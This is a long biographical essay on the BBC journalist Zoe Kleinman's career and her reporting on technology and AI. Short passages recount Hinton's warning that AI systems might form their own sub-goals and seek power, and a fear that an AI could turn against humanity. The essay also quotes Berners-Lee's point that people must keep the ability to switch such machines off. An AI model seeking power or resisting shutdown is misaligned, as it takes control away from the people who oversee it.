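# Zoe Kleinman: the career of the BBC's technology editor

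## From web producer to technology reporter, 2003 to 2020

Zoe Kleinman is a British journalist who joined the BBC in 2003 and has been its Technology Editor since September 2021. She covers technology companies, their products and government efforts to regulate them, mostly for people with no technical training. The Marketing Society's *Zoe Kleinman*, an undated profile from her time as a reporter, puts her audience in the millions across radio, television and online. It highlights Today, the morning news programme on Radio 4, and BBC World News, the corporation's international television channel.

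A BBC specialist editor, such as the political editor, is a senior on-air journalist who reports the main stories in one subject and explains what they mean. Despite the title, the editor does not run a desk or decide what goes out. Kleinman described her job in March 2025 to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, an informal group of MPs and peers. According to the transcript in APPG AI's *AI, Cybersecurity and Data Privacy* (2025), she said that she reported "a wide range of tech-themed news stories" on television, radio and digital platforms, and that she was not there to speak for the BBC.

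The BBC's rule of due impartiality limits what Kleinman can say on air. "Due" means that the balance should suit the subject, so a reporter need not give a baseless claim the same time as a well-supported one. A BBC journalist may offer a judgement based on evidence, but not a personal opinion on a matter of public controversy. She can tell viewers that a gadget does not work as advertised, or that a company has broken a similar promise before, but not which party has the better policy on online safety. The distinction is less clear in practice, since deciding what the evidence supports is itself a judgement.

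### Education and first jobs at the BBC

Kleinman studied at the University of Southampton. Great British Speakers, one of several agencies that offer her for events, says that she studied English and came to the BBC without a background in technology. No profile mentions a job in journalism before 2003. Much of the public account of her early career comes from speaker agencies, which have an interest in making her sound important. This affects the reliability of some of their claims more than others.

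Kleinman joined the BBC in 2003 and moved through web production and features editing to technology, according to Speakers Associates' *Zoe Kleinman*. She is usually said to have been a web producer for Working Lunch, a BBC Two programme about business and personal finance, and then features editor at Ariel, the BBC's staff magazine. If she did hold the Ariel post, she had left it by March 2010, when the magazine's staff list named Clare Bolt as features editor.

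It is unclear when Kleinman began covering technology, because her own accounts differ. In a 2020 interview with the University of Southampton, she said she had worked with the technology team most weeks for ten years, which would mean she started in 2010. In March 2025, she told APPG AI that she had covered technology for 18 years, which would mean she started in 2007. Speakers Associates says she was a senior technology reporter from 2009.

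The ten years seem to be a round number, since she said she spent them in the newsroom at New Broadcasting House in London, and BBC News did not move there until 2012 and 2013. The two remarks also refer to slightly different things, because a reporter can write about technology before joining a team dedicated to it. She probably began covering technology around 2007 and joined the team in 2009 or 2010, but these dates are a reconstruction.

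### On the technology team

The team served several outlets. Kleinman reported for Click, the BBC's television programme about technology, appeared on BBC World News and Today, and took turns presenting Tech Tent, a 26-minute Friday programme on the World Service. Roxhill Media's *In the hot seat*, a guide for people in public relations, lists her among the programme's frequent hosts, alongside Rory Cellan-Jones, Jane Wakefield and Chris Foxx. According to the guide, people had to pitch same-day stories before 8.45 in the morning and give about two weeks' notice for television, radio or a trip outside London.

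In many of her features from these years she was the test subject. She tried to survive for 48 hours on the Isle of Man using only Bitcoin and found, according to The Marketing Society, that beer was easier to buy than breakfast. She flew selfie-taking drones in the Nevada desert, spent a night in a house full of robots, and climbed Everest in virtual reality from a hotel room in Las Vegas. These pieces are light, though the Bitcoin trip did test whether a much-publicised currency could buy ordinary things in ordinary shops.

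The Speakers Agency also lists heavier subjects, including gender bias in Silicon Valley and the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that acquired data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality-quiz app, mostly without their knowledge. Some accounts of Kleinman's career say she investigated the affair, but the Speakers Agency, which has no reason to undersell her, says only that she "reported on" it.

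It is safer to say that Kleinman covered the Cambridge Analytica story than that she investigated it, because no profile credits her with a finding of her own. The Observer, the New York Times and Channel 4 News broke the story in March 2018 with the help of Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the company, and the rest of the press followed. Explaining it to a mass audience still took work, since few people knew how much an app could learn about its users' friends.

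### Children's spending in online games, 2019

The agencies make their largest claims about a set of stories on children who ran up bills in video games. Speakers Corner's *Zoe Kleinman* describes these as her exclusives. The best documented is BBC News' *'The kids emptied our bank account playing Fifa'*, about a family in Hampshire. The games website AltChar's *EA under fire after minors empty bank accounts on FIFA 19* (2019) dates the BBC story to 9 July 2019.

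Four children, all under ten, spent nearly £550 in three weeks on the family's Nintendo Switch, buying packs of players for their team in Fifa 19, a football game from the American publisher Electronic Arts (EA). Packs cost real money, and buyers see which players they have got only after paying. The children did not get Lionel Messi, the player they most wanted. Their father had bought one pack for around £8, not realising that the children saw how he did it. He had not protected the Nintendo account with its own PIN, and the receipts went to an old email address with a full inbox. He and his wife found out when their card failed because their bank account was empty.

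Nintendo agreed to a full refund. EA declined to comment and sent a link to its advice on spending controls. The father admitted he had been careless, but he also called the packs essentially gambling. Andrew Przybylski of the Oxford Internet Institute told the BBC that there was no good evidence that "loot boxes" (the general name for bundles of game items with hidden contents) were gambling. He added that the lack of hard data was a concern, since the companies held it and had not shared it with independent scientists. The article also explains how to turn on spending limits on four kinds of device.

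More families came forward. A week later AltChar wrote that the BBC's report seemed to have prompted many more to do so, and BBC News' *Fifa packs and loot boxes 'not gambling' in UK* mentioned dozens of parents whose children were spending hundreds of pounds.

Speakers Associates says that this reporting "triggered" a parliamentary committee inquiry, but the inquiry was already under way. It was held by the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs that scrutinises government policy, and examined immersive and addictive technologies. Parliament's entry for the final report, *Immersive and addictive technologies* (Culture, Media and Sport Committee, 2019), dates the inquiry to 31 October 2018. Kerr (2018), in *UK Parliament launches inquiry into 'immersive and addictive' tech*, reported the launch on 11 December, with a deadline for evidence of 14 January.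 Even the December date is seven months before the Fifa story.

The committee's chair, Damian Collins, gave Kerr a different reason for starting the inquiry. He said MPs had heard repeated concerns during their other recent inquiries about the time people spent in online worlds and the addictive side of games and social media. The list of topics included links between gaming and gambling from the outset.

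By the summer the inquiry was far along. The House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2019) for 12 February records its first session, with Przybylski among the witnesses. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019) for 2 July, a week before the Hampshire family's story appeared, ends at question 1,553. If anything, the inquiry influenced the BBC's reporting. The Fifa article quotes an EA vice-president, Kerry Hopkins, who had told MPs in June that the company's packs were "quite ethical and quite fun".

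Speakers Corner and The Speakers Agency make the smaller claim that politicians discussed the stories and that the stories led to a committee hearing on gaming and gambling. The dates are consistent with this, as the Gambling Commission, which regulates gambling in Britain, appeared before the same committee later in July. Its officials explained that a prize must be money or have monetary value to fall under gambling law, and that Fifa packs fell outside it because players had no official way to cash in the contents. They conceded that unauthorised websites did trade such items, and that EA faced "a constant battle" against them.

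BBC News described the parents' complaints in its report of that hearing but did not say that they had caused it. The committee was already studying loot boxes and had good reason to call the gambling regulator anyway. At least one MP very probably noticed the stories, and they may well have sharpened the questions. A still weaker claim, that a parliamentary hearing cited her reporting, is plausible for the same reason, but the agencies cite no transcript passage to confirm it.

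The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee published its conclusions on 12 September 2019. Its summary, *What more can be done to protect children from the potential harms* (2019), recommends that companies stop selling loot boxes to children until there is robust evidence that they do no harm. The MPs also wanted ministers to bring loot boxes under the Gambling Act as games of chance, and wanted games companies to pay a levy for independent research.

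The summary mentions gamers who had contacted the committee directly. BBC News' *'Ban kids from loot box gambling in games'* mentions young adults with debts of thousands of pounds, and an admission by Jagex, the maker of RuneScape, that a player could spend up to £1,000 a week. Neither credits the families who had talked to the BBC, and the BBC had good reason to say so if the committee had relied on them.

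The recommendations did not quickly become law either. The UK government's *Government response to the Digital, Culture, Media & Sport Select Committee Report* (2020), published the following June, promised a call for evidence on loot boxes to inform a review of the Gambling Act. Ministers were not inclined to impose the levy because they thought it would fall hardest on small firms. Kleinman's stories connected a dry regulatory question to a family's finances, which is a fair achievement for a technology reporter, though a much smaller one than starting an inquiry.

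### The health team, 2020

In January 2020 Kleinman was in Las Vegas for CES, the annual consumer electronics show. By the end of March she was reporting only on coronavirus. She told the University of Southampton that a senior editor had phoned on her day off, a few days before the national lockdown, and asked whether she would join the health reporters "for a little while" and go up to full-time hours. She started four days later, working from home on a laptop. She used a good recorder and microphone for radio and a cheap smartphone tripod for television, and put a duvet over her head when she needed better acoustics.

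Kleinman called the pandemic the gravest story of her career and said she had previously thought Brexit would remain so. She spent the first week learning the subject. The search for treatments, a vaccine, ventilators and protective equipment moved at a speed she knew from the technology industry. She made this optimistic comparison in the first months of the pandemic, more as encouragement than as analysis.

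When she discussed technology itself, she talked about how fast habits had changed. She said Zoom, WhatsApp, Houseparty and Microsoft Teams were keeping communities together, and that she had gone from not much enjoying video meetings to looking forward to them. She wondered what would remain of this afterwards. She spoke as a user as much as a reporter, and more warmly about the companies involved than in her stories on in-game spending.

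She was more pointed about public information. People wanted reliable answers to both broad questions, such as when a vaccine would arrive, and local ones, such as how many cases there were in their own city, and she thought the media had a heavy responsibility to get the balance right. Audiences for the BBC's regional television and radio had surged as people looked for local news. This was a useful correction for a journalist who worked mainly for national and global audiences, because people in Southampton could not learn what was happening there from a national figure.

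The move was a secondment. By the time restrictions began to ease, she was dividing her time between health and technology. According to Speakers Corner, she spent about a year on the pandemic alongside her other work.

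## Technology Editor from 2021, and the rise of AI on the beat

In September 2021 the BBC promoted Kleinman from technology reporter to Technology Editor. Ahmed (2021) reported the move on 21 September in *BBC News appoints Kleinman tech editor*, a short notice for an American website about business journalists. Its list of subjects she had covered includes cybersecurity, robotics, video gaming, wearables, women in tech, drones, device launches and industry news, but not AI.

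### Was she the first?

Ahmed called her "a technology editor", but the speaker agencies A-Speakers and JLA describe her as the "first ever" and "the BBC's first Technology Editor" respectively. Kleinman was the guest on The Addition's 2022 podcast episode *Meet The BBC's First-Ever Tech Editor* and discussed being the first, so she presumably accepts the description.

Taken literally, the claim is wrong. Darren Waters explained why the BBC was sending its first permanent technology reporter to San Francisco in the late 2000s. Talking Biz News, following a story in The Guardian, gave his title as technology editor for the BBC News site. Tim Weber, who had helped to launch the site in 1997, was business and technology editor for BBC Interactive, according to *BBC business and tech editor Tim Weber leaving in June*. Leo Kelion was the website's technology desk editor. The Family Online Safety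 Institute's profile, *Leo Kelion*, describes his job as managing a team of online writers and video journalists, with some television and radio interviews.

Waters, Weber and Kelion held their titles on the online side. The BBC's main on-air technology journalist was Rory Cellan-Jones, whose title was correspondent. He took that post at the start of 2007 with a brief to expand the BBC's coverage, according to the Isle of Wight Literary Festival's *Rory Cellan-Jones*. The Computer History Museum describes him as covering technology for television, radio and the website, more or less as Kleinman does now, so working across every outlet was not new in 2021 either.

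The rank does seem to have been new. At the BBC an on-air editor is senior to a correspondent, and the title put technology alongside subjects such as politics and business that already had an editor. The BBC did not simply rename Cellan-Jones's job, although he was about to leave after 40 years. Ahmed (2021) reported in *BBC appoints Cieslak tech correspondent* on 1 October that Marc Cieslak had become a technology correspondent, and in *BBC taps McCallum as technology reporter* on 9 November that Shiona McCallum had then joined as a technology reporter. The BBC was building a larger team, with Kleinman as its most senior voice on air. It is probably accurate to call her "the first on-air Technology Editor for BBC News as a whole".

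### Where her work appears

Kleinman still appears on the television and radio outlets she worked for as a reporter and, according to JLA, she also appears in videos for TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. She may have to adapt a single story for several of these on the same day.

In a television bulletin, Kleinman has a couple of minutes and needs pictures, but AI is hard to film because it mostly runs inside data centres. On Today, she may have to answer a presenter's questions live, with no chance to revise her wording. World Service listeners may know nothing about British institutions, so she has to explain them or leave them out. Short social videos reach people who did not go looking for news and can scroll away within seconds.

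Online text has more room for qualifications, as her report from Aberdeen in March 2024 shows. Long analytical articles, which the BBC labels InDepth, also need a sustained argument, as in her 2025 piece on billionaires' bunkers. Audiences at live events are more specialised, and the BBC's impartiality rule still applies. She spoke to APPG AI in a House of Lords committee room on 10 March 2025, and she reportedly joined a Royal Academy of Engineering panel on health diagnostics in July 2024. Dated examples of her broadcasting are harder to find than examples of her writing, because bulletins and live radio leave much less of a public record.

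### Twitter, just before ChatGPT

Elon Musk completed his $44bn purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022 and cut about half its staff in little more than a week. For a technology editor, this was an older kind of story, about who owned a familiar product, who would moderate it and whether its users would stay.

JLA lists the takeover under Kleinman's "investigative and reporting work" but doesn't credit her with any particular discovery about it. On 16 November she appeared on The Addition, where she and the host, Charlotte Henry, discussed how technology news was changing and what would come next for some of the biggest companies. The show notes link to a BBC explainer about Twitter users moving to Mastodon, a social network made up of many separately run servers with no single owner. Kleinman may not have written the explainer, but it is a good example of what the story required from the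 BBC, because many people had heard that they should leave Twitter for Mastodon and didn't know what it was.

Two weeks after the podcast, OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, May 2023

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks helped make systems like ChatGPT possible. In early May 2023, aged 75, he announced in the New York Times that he had left Google and partly regretted his life's work. The BBC then interviewed him.

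Bibliographies credit the main article, BBC News' *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, to Kleinman and her colleague Chris Vallance. It is less clear who interviewed Hinton. The article and the page for the video, BBC News' *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton tells the BBC of AI dangers*, both attribute his answers to an interview with "the BBC", which the video page dates to the Monday. Kleinman may well have conducted it, but the shared byline does not prove that she did, since BBC journalists often write up their colleagues' interviews.

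Hinton thought chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people but soon might be. He believed GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, already had far more general knowledge than any person but was worse at reasoning. He attributed its greater knowledge to the way digital systems learn. Many copies of a system can share the same weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how a model responds. The copies can learn separately and instantly share what they have learnt. Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all knew something as soon as one of them had learnt it.

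The BBC also asked him what he meant by "bad actors". He described what he called a nightmare scenario, in which someone like Vladimir Putin let robots create their own sub-goals. A machine might then decide it needed more power. The worry is that a system could seek power without anyone asking it to, because power is useful for almost any goal.

The full article gives a fair account of Hinton's views, which were more mixed than its headline about danger. He expected AI to bring many more benefits than risks in the shorter term and did not think people should stop developing it. If the United States stopped, he said, China would "just get a big lead". Kleinman and Vallance also reported his praise for Google as "very responsible" and mentioned the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause on more advanced systems, which Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, had signed.

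The explanations are weaker than the reporting. The article compares neural networks to the human brain in how they learn and process information, but a few paragraphs later Hinton says digital intelligence is "very different" from ours. It also presents ChatGPT as part of "the rise of AGI". Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, and Hinton had just told the BBC that GPT-4 fell short in reasoning. The intended term was probably generative AI, which is software that produces text or images. The mistake is serious in an introductory article because it gives newcomers the impression that a disputed future technology has already arrived.

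The ending also only just stays within the BBC's impartiality rule. The writers describe AI as a speeding train and add that "the concern" is that it will one day build its own tracks. The sentence complies because it attributes the fear to unnamed others. But the article mentions Yann LeCun only as a fellow winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, although he was publicly arguing that such fears were overblown. Quoting him would have made the balance easier to defend.

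### The Bletchley Park summit, November 2023

Six months later, on 1 and 2 November 2023, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. According to the AI Security Institute's *First AI Safety Summit*, world leaders and top companies agreed that the risks of advanced AI are significant and that testing is important.

Some accounts of Kleinman's career say that she covered the Bletchley summit and interviewed Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. She was very likely there, given her role as the BBC's Technology Editor, but the interview is more doubtful. The BBC link cited for the interview is dead, and its headline concerns a landmark agreement on AI between Britain and the United States. That fits the agreement the two governments signed in April 2024 better than anything at the summit. JLA's biography mentions a night in a house full of robots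 but does not mention Sunak. She may have asked him questions, as many reporters did that week, but the claim of an interview needs better evidence.

### Mammograms in Aberdeen, March 2024

Kleinman's Aberdeen story was about a different kind of AI from Hinton's chatbots, with results that were easier to count. She visited NHS Grampian, the health service for north-east Scotland, to see Mia, a tool that looks for signs of cancer on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). Her report for BBC News, *NHS AI test spots tiny cancers missed by doctors*, appeared in March 2024.

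The trial included 10,889 women and ran from February to October 2023, according to Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine. Only 81 of them did not want the software to review their scans. In ordinary British screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third doctor examines it if they disagree. In Aberdeen, Mia provided a further check after two people had judged a scan normal. Gerald Lip, the doctor in charge, called it "a safety net" on Today.

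Mia picked out 55 scans that doctors had passed as normal. The hospital called those women back and found that 11 had cancer, TechInformed reported from Lip's account. The other 44 were false alarms, about four for every thousand women screened. Roughly one in five women recalled by the British programme turns out to have cancer, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, so Mia's recalls were about as reliable as the usual ones.

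Kleinman's article explains that Mia raised some false alarms because it had no access to patients' histories and so flagged cysts that doctors already knew were harmless. But the article does not give the figure of 44, which would have helped readers because the headline gives only the successes.

She told the story through Barbara, one of the 11 patients, who had a 6mm tumour. Barbara needed an operation but only five days of radiotherapy, and without Mia she might have waited three years for her next routine scan. Kleinman added that 90% of patients whose tumours are smaller than 15mm when found survive the next five years. Survival rates can make screening look more effective than it is, because finding a cancer earlier starts the five-year count earlier, even if the patient doesn't live any longer.

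Otherwise the article is careful about the evidence. Kleinman called the trial "just one early test, by one product in one location" and pointed out that the results had not been peer reviewed. She attributed the promise of results in three days instead of 14 to Mia's developer, Kheiron Medical Technologies. She explained that health regulations had required the developers to switch off the tool's ability to learn during use, and that every update needed a new review. When she asked Lip whether software like this might one day take his job, he said he saw it as "a friend" and hoped it would give him more time with patients.

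Two of her statements now look less well supported. She wrote that the University of Aberdeen had independently validated the research, but the team behind the published study included software developers from Kheiron as well as scientists and clinicians. She also reported the hope that Mia could replace one of the two radiologists, halving each pair's workload. Davidson (2024), announcing the results on 21 March, put the reduction at up to 30%, based on a model of how screening might work. During the trial, people still reviewed every case.

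The peer-reviewed results appeared in Nature Cancer on 10 March 2026, according to Aberdeen Business News. The researchers simulated 17 ways of adding the software to the screening process. In the best combination, Mia replaced one of the two human readers and also served as an extra check at the end. The researchers found that AI could raise cancer detection by 10.4%, slightly below the 12% in the 2024 announcement, and could cut workload by more than 30%. Most of the additional cancers were invasive and high grade, which partly answers the concern that sensitive screening mainly finds tumours that would never have caused harm.

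The central claim in Kleinman's report held up, though it has not yet changed national practice. When the study came out, the UK National Screening Committee still did not recommend AI for the breast screening programme. It had earlier found the evidence insufficient in quality and quantity. A larger trial, EDITH, will test AI at sites across the country. Kheiron has since become part of DeepHealth, an American medical imaging software company.

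### Her present title

The August 2026 version of JLA's page is headed "BBC Technology Editor", but its biography calls Kleinman "Technology and AI Editor". The BBC's own usage is better evidence, and a BBC byline from May 2026 has "Technology editor". In March 2025, APPG AI listed her as Technology Editor, senior on-air journalist and presenter. No announcement of a new post appears to have followed, so Technology Editor remains the safer title.

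The longer version may be an agency's embellishment or an informal description of what she now does. JLA offers her to event organisers as a speaker on only one topic, artificial intelligence.

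## Two AI articles examined: billionaires' bunkers and the Musk-Altman trial

In October 2025 Kleinman wrote a BBC InDepth article, *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* AlterNet, an American political news site, names her as the author, and LatestLY, an Indian news site, summarised the article on 10 October. Kleinman uses rich men's shelters to introduce the questions of whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close and whether ordinary people should fear it.

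### The bunkers

Her first example is Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg's 1,400-acre ranch on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. The plans reportedly include a shelter with its own energy and food supplies, and the builders had to sign non-disclosure agreements. Zuckerberg denied that the underground space of about 5,000 square feet was a doomsday bunker and compared it to a basement. Kleinman also cites Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, who has talked of "apocalypse insurance" and thought that up to half of Silicon Valley's super-rich had some, often a house in New Zealand.

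These stories were mostly old, which weakens their connection with AI, because some of the very rich were clearly preparing for disaster years before ChatGPT. Zuckerberg has been building on Kauai since 2014, according to *Technobillionaires Prepare for the Apocalypse*, a retelling of the BBC article by the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. Dupré, in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, adds that Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, described his stockpile to the New Yorker in 2016. It included guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, which would be more useful in a pandemic or a war than against a superintelligent machine.

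The link to AI therefore depends mostly on a remark attributed to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist. In 2023 he reportedly told colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." Kleinman took the quote from *Empire of AI*, a book by the journalist Karen Hao.

*OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) gives Sutskever's reasoning, also from Hao's book. He expected governments around the world to want AGI badly, so the scientists who had built it would need protection. Kleinman's article centres on the paradox that the people building AI are frightened of it. Sutskever's fear, at least in that conversation, was of what people would do to get AGI, which supports the paradox less strongly than fear of the technology itself would. But one researcher who was present told Hao that Sutskever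 belonged to a group who thought AGI would bring about "a rapture", so his motives may not have been purely practical.

A billionaire's former bodyguard told Kleinman that in a real catastrophe, the security team would first get rid of the boss and take the bunker.

### Forecasts, hopes and fears

The case that AGI is near comes from three heads of AI companies. Altman said in December 2024 that it would arrive sooner than most people thought. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected it in five to ten years, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written that "powerful AI" could exist as early as 2026. These forecasts are hard to compare because Altman gave no date and Amodei used his own term.

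Kleinman next quotes Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, who complains that the industry keeps moving the goalposts. Hall says the scientific community finds the technology amazing but "nowhere near human intelligence". Babak Hodjat, chief technology officer of the IT services company Cognizant, agrees that AGI would first need fundamental breakthroughs.

Hall's appeal to "the scientific community" was too sweeping even in 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, one of that community's most prominent members, thought machines might soon be more intelligent than people. Kleinman had co-reported his warnings two years earlier.

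Kleinman reports optimists' hopes that AGI will cure deadly diseases, halt climate change and supply endless clean energy. Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income" and a personal robot for anyone who wants one. Kleinman then describes "a scary side", asking whether terrorists could hijack the technology as a weapon, or whether an AI might blame humanity for the world's problems and destroy it.

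She puts these two fears in one sentence, although they call for different remedies. Keeping AI from terrorists mainly means limiting who has access to it. Losing control of AI would be dangerous even if every user meant well. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, addresses this second fear in the article when he says that people must be able to switch off a machine that is smarter than they are.

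Her version of the second fear is also the least convincing, because it requires a machine that passes judgement on humanity. The power-seeking that Hinton had described to the BBC in 2023 is more plausible because it requires no such judgement. A reader who finds the vengeful machine silly could easily dismiss the whole worry.

Kleinman reports that Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. The order had required developers of powerful models to share their safety test results with the federal government.

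### The last word goes to the doubters

The later part of the article mostly quotes people who think the talk of AGI is overblown. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told Kleinman that the idea of an artificial general intelligence is as absurd as that of an "artificial general vehicle". He said he flies to Kenya, drives to the university and walks to the cafeteria, and no single vehicle could do all three.

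Lawrence explains the comparison at more length in Koetsier's *AGI*, a podcast interview. A vehicle that carries more is heavier and therefore slower, so a designer has to know what the vehicle is for. He thinks minds face similar trade-offs. Some people plan well and others improvise well, and who does better depends on how uncertain the task is. He also objects to the idea that intelligence is a single quantity, like height, and traces that idea to Charles Spearman and the eugenicist Francis Galton.

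The analogy works against the idea of one perfect mind, but less well against AGI in the usual sense, which doesn't require the best possible design for every task. Software can also switch methods between tasks far more easily than a lorry can turn into a bicycle. Lawrence told Koetsier that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were "absolutely extraordinary", but he worries that talk of AGI misleads governments and takes influence away from teachers, doctors and others who know what their work needs.

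Vince Lynch, who runs the Californian AI company IV.AI, gives Kleinman a commercial explanation for the forecast. He says a company that claims to be building the smartest thing ever made will attract money. This is a fair warning about Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, but it doesn't explain Hinton, who left his job at Google before he spoke out. Lynch and Hodjat also work for companies that sell AI, though they had less to gain from this particular forecast. When Kleinman asked Lynch whether AGI would ever arrive, he paused for a long time and said he didn't know.

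She ends the article by granting that AI already beats people at some things but arguing that the human brain still wins biologically, with about 86 billion neurons and 600 trillion synapses, the connections between them. These counts are poor evidence about intelligence, because an African elephant has roughly three times as many neurons as a person but doesn't have human-level general intelligence.

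Hodjat's closing point is stronger. A person who hears that astronomers have found life on another planet learns it at once and thinks differently afterwards. A language model's weights do not change during a conversation, so it has the fact only while someone keeps supplying it. Developers can make a model save notes and read them later, but Hodjat considers such workarounds much inferior to human learning.

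The article thus counters every forecast with an objection, but quotes no one from the other side answering the objections. This does not necessarily breach due impartiality, since many researchers shared these doubts in October 2025. But Kleinman's conclusion depends a good deal on the order of the quotations. If the article had quoted Hinton or someone like him after Lynch, the same reporting would have left readers more worried.

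Kleinman's article opens with a billionaire's bunker and leaves its scepticism for the end, so it will reach many people as a story about bunkers. Much of the scepticism was lost when others retold it. AlterNet and LatestLY kept the bunkers but left out all the sceptics. Dupré quoted Hall, and dev.ua quoted Hall and Hodjat, but none of the four mentioned Lawrence or Lynch.

Hall's doubt has held up worst, because "nowhere near" is no longer a good description of the distance to human intelligence. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), published on 30 July, described "a summer of extraordinary yet unsettling leaps in capabilities", which had persuaded industry leaders that progress might soon have to slow. Lawrence objects to the concept of AGI, so better models don't refute his argument. Lynch had said that AGI was not two years away, and that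 period ends in October 2027.

### Musk against Altman

Kleinman's analysis of 19 May 2026 is more about the industry than the technology. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit to develop AI for the good of humanity. Musk provided early funding and left after the others refused to give him more control. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, of betraying that mission by building a profit-making business with billions of dollars from Microsoft. He wanted the court to remove Altman. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had no conditions attached and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Altman accused Musk of trying to weaken a rival to his own AI company, xAI.

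The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. According to Michigan Public (2026), the jury was advisory, so the decision formally belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She immediately accepted the verdict and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal, but she suggested this would be difficult because whether he missed the deadline is a question of fact, Fortune (2026) reported.

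Kleinman argued that the verdict vindicated the AI race as ordinary business. The practical consequences support her, since Altman kept his job and OpenAI kept its structure. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) put the company's value at $852 billion and said it was still on course for what could be one of the largest stock market listings in history.

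"Vindicated" is too strong a word for the ruling. According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and never reached Musk's allegations. No court has found that OpenAI was entitled to turn a charity's work into a business on this scale. Gonzalez Rogers had also made clear early on that she did not want the trial to become a debate about the dangers of AI, so the outcome is not evidence of whether the race is safe.

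### The Delhi summit

Kleinman's account of the industry's rivalries also includes the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, called 13 technology leaders on stage to join hands and raise them. Altman and Amodei, who were standing next to each other, avoided each other's hands for several seconds and eventually raised separate fists.

O'Brien (2026) reported in *How Modi's AI handholding moment backfired* that Altman said afterwards he had been confused and hadn't known what they were supposed to be doing. Anthropic declined to comment. Viewers had good reason to see hostility in the scene. Amodei had left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021, promising a clearer focus on safety. Earlier in February, Anthropic had run Super Bowl commercials ridiculing OpenAI for putting advertisements in ChatGPT, and Altman had called the commercials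 dishonest.

The summit's agenda is better evidence for Kleinman's argument than the clip. Axios (2026) described the Delhi summit as continuing a shift towards business and away from safety that had begun at the previous year's summit. Less than three years after Bletchley Park, companies were using these summits to announce investments and partnerships.

### Did the whole industry lose?

Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* drew the opposite conclusion from the same verdict, based on what came out in court. In 2017 OpenAI's executives had worried that Musk "could become a dictator", and Musk later suggested folding the organisation into Tesla. When the board dismissed Altman for a few days in 2023, he pleaded by text to attend its meetings. OpenAI also discussed a merger with Anthropic at that time.

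These records are good evidence about the people who founded OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about "the entire AI industry", most of which was not involved in the trial. Axios relies on two critics for the wider claim. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, told Axios that the motive was power, not love of humanity. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wants alternatives to the few companies that now dominate. Axios adds that public approval of AI had fallen below that of the war in Iran, but it does not show that the trial contributed to this. It also acknowledges that Altman emerged from the case stronger.

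Kleinman and Axios disagree more about which standard to apply than about the facts. Founders of ordinary companies quarrel over control, and they need investors' money to keep up with competitors. By that standard, nothing in the emails is very shocking. But OpenAI's founders had promised something better than an ordinary company, and Axios judged them by that promise. Axios's reading has more evidence behind it on motives, while Kleinman's is the better guide to what the companies could do next.

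Neither reading settles whether a technology this important should be an ordinary business. Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, raised that question when she told The Philadelphia Inquirer that for-profit corporations, not a government-led initiative, were developing AI.

### The calls to slow down

By the end of the summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the American government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. They would all be better off cooperating, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others.

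In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed, according to *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (CNA, 2026). Altman and Musk had been opponents in court less than four months earlier. *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* (Ingham, 2026) reported that OpenAI also pushed its stock market listing into 2027. Researchers interviewed for *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) said that the leading companies were still too focused on racing and that safety was falling behind.

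These events suggest that the AI race is not business as usual, since companies seldom ask for limits on their main product. Given her job, Kleinman very probably discussed them on air, but no dated article or broadcast by her on the September calls has been found.

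## Her statement to parliamentarians on AI and data, March 2025

On 10 March 2025, Kleinman spoke for about six minutes about AI and data law to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence. Her articles mostly present the arguments of the people she quotes, but in this talk she gave some advice of her own. She spoke in a House of Lords committee room, and some accounts of her career, including JLA's, say that she gave this evidence "before the House of Lords". However, the group is not a committee of either House.

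### An informal group in a Lords committee room

An all-party group cannot summon witnesses, and ministers do not have to answer its reports. APPG AI met that evening from 5.30 to 7pm. Labour MP Allison Gardner and Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones were joint chairs. Kleinman was one of five speakers. The others worked for AstraZeneca, Airbus Protect and two smaller companies, Uptitude and Plexal.

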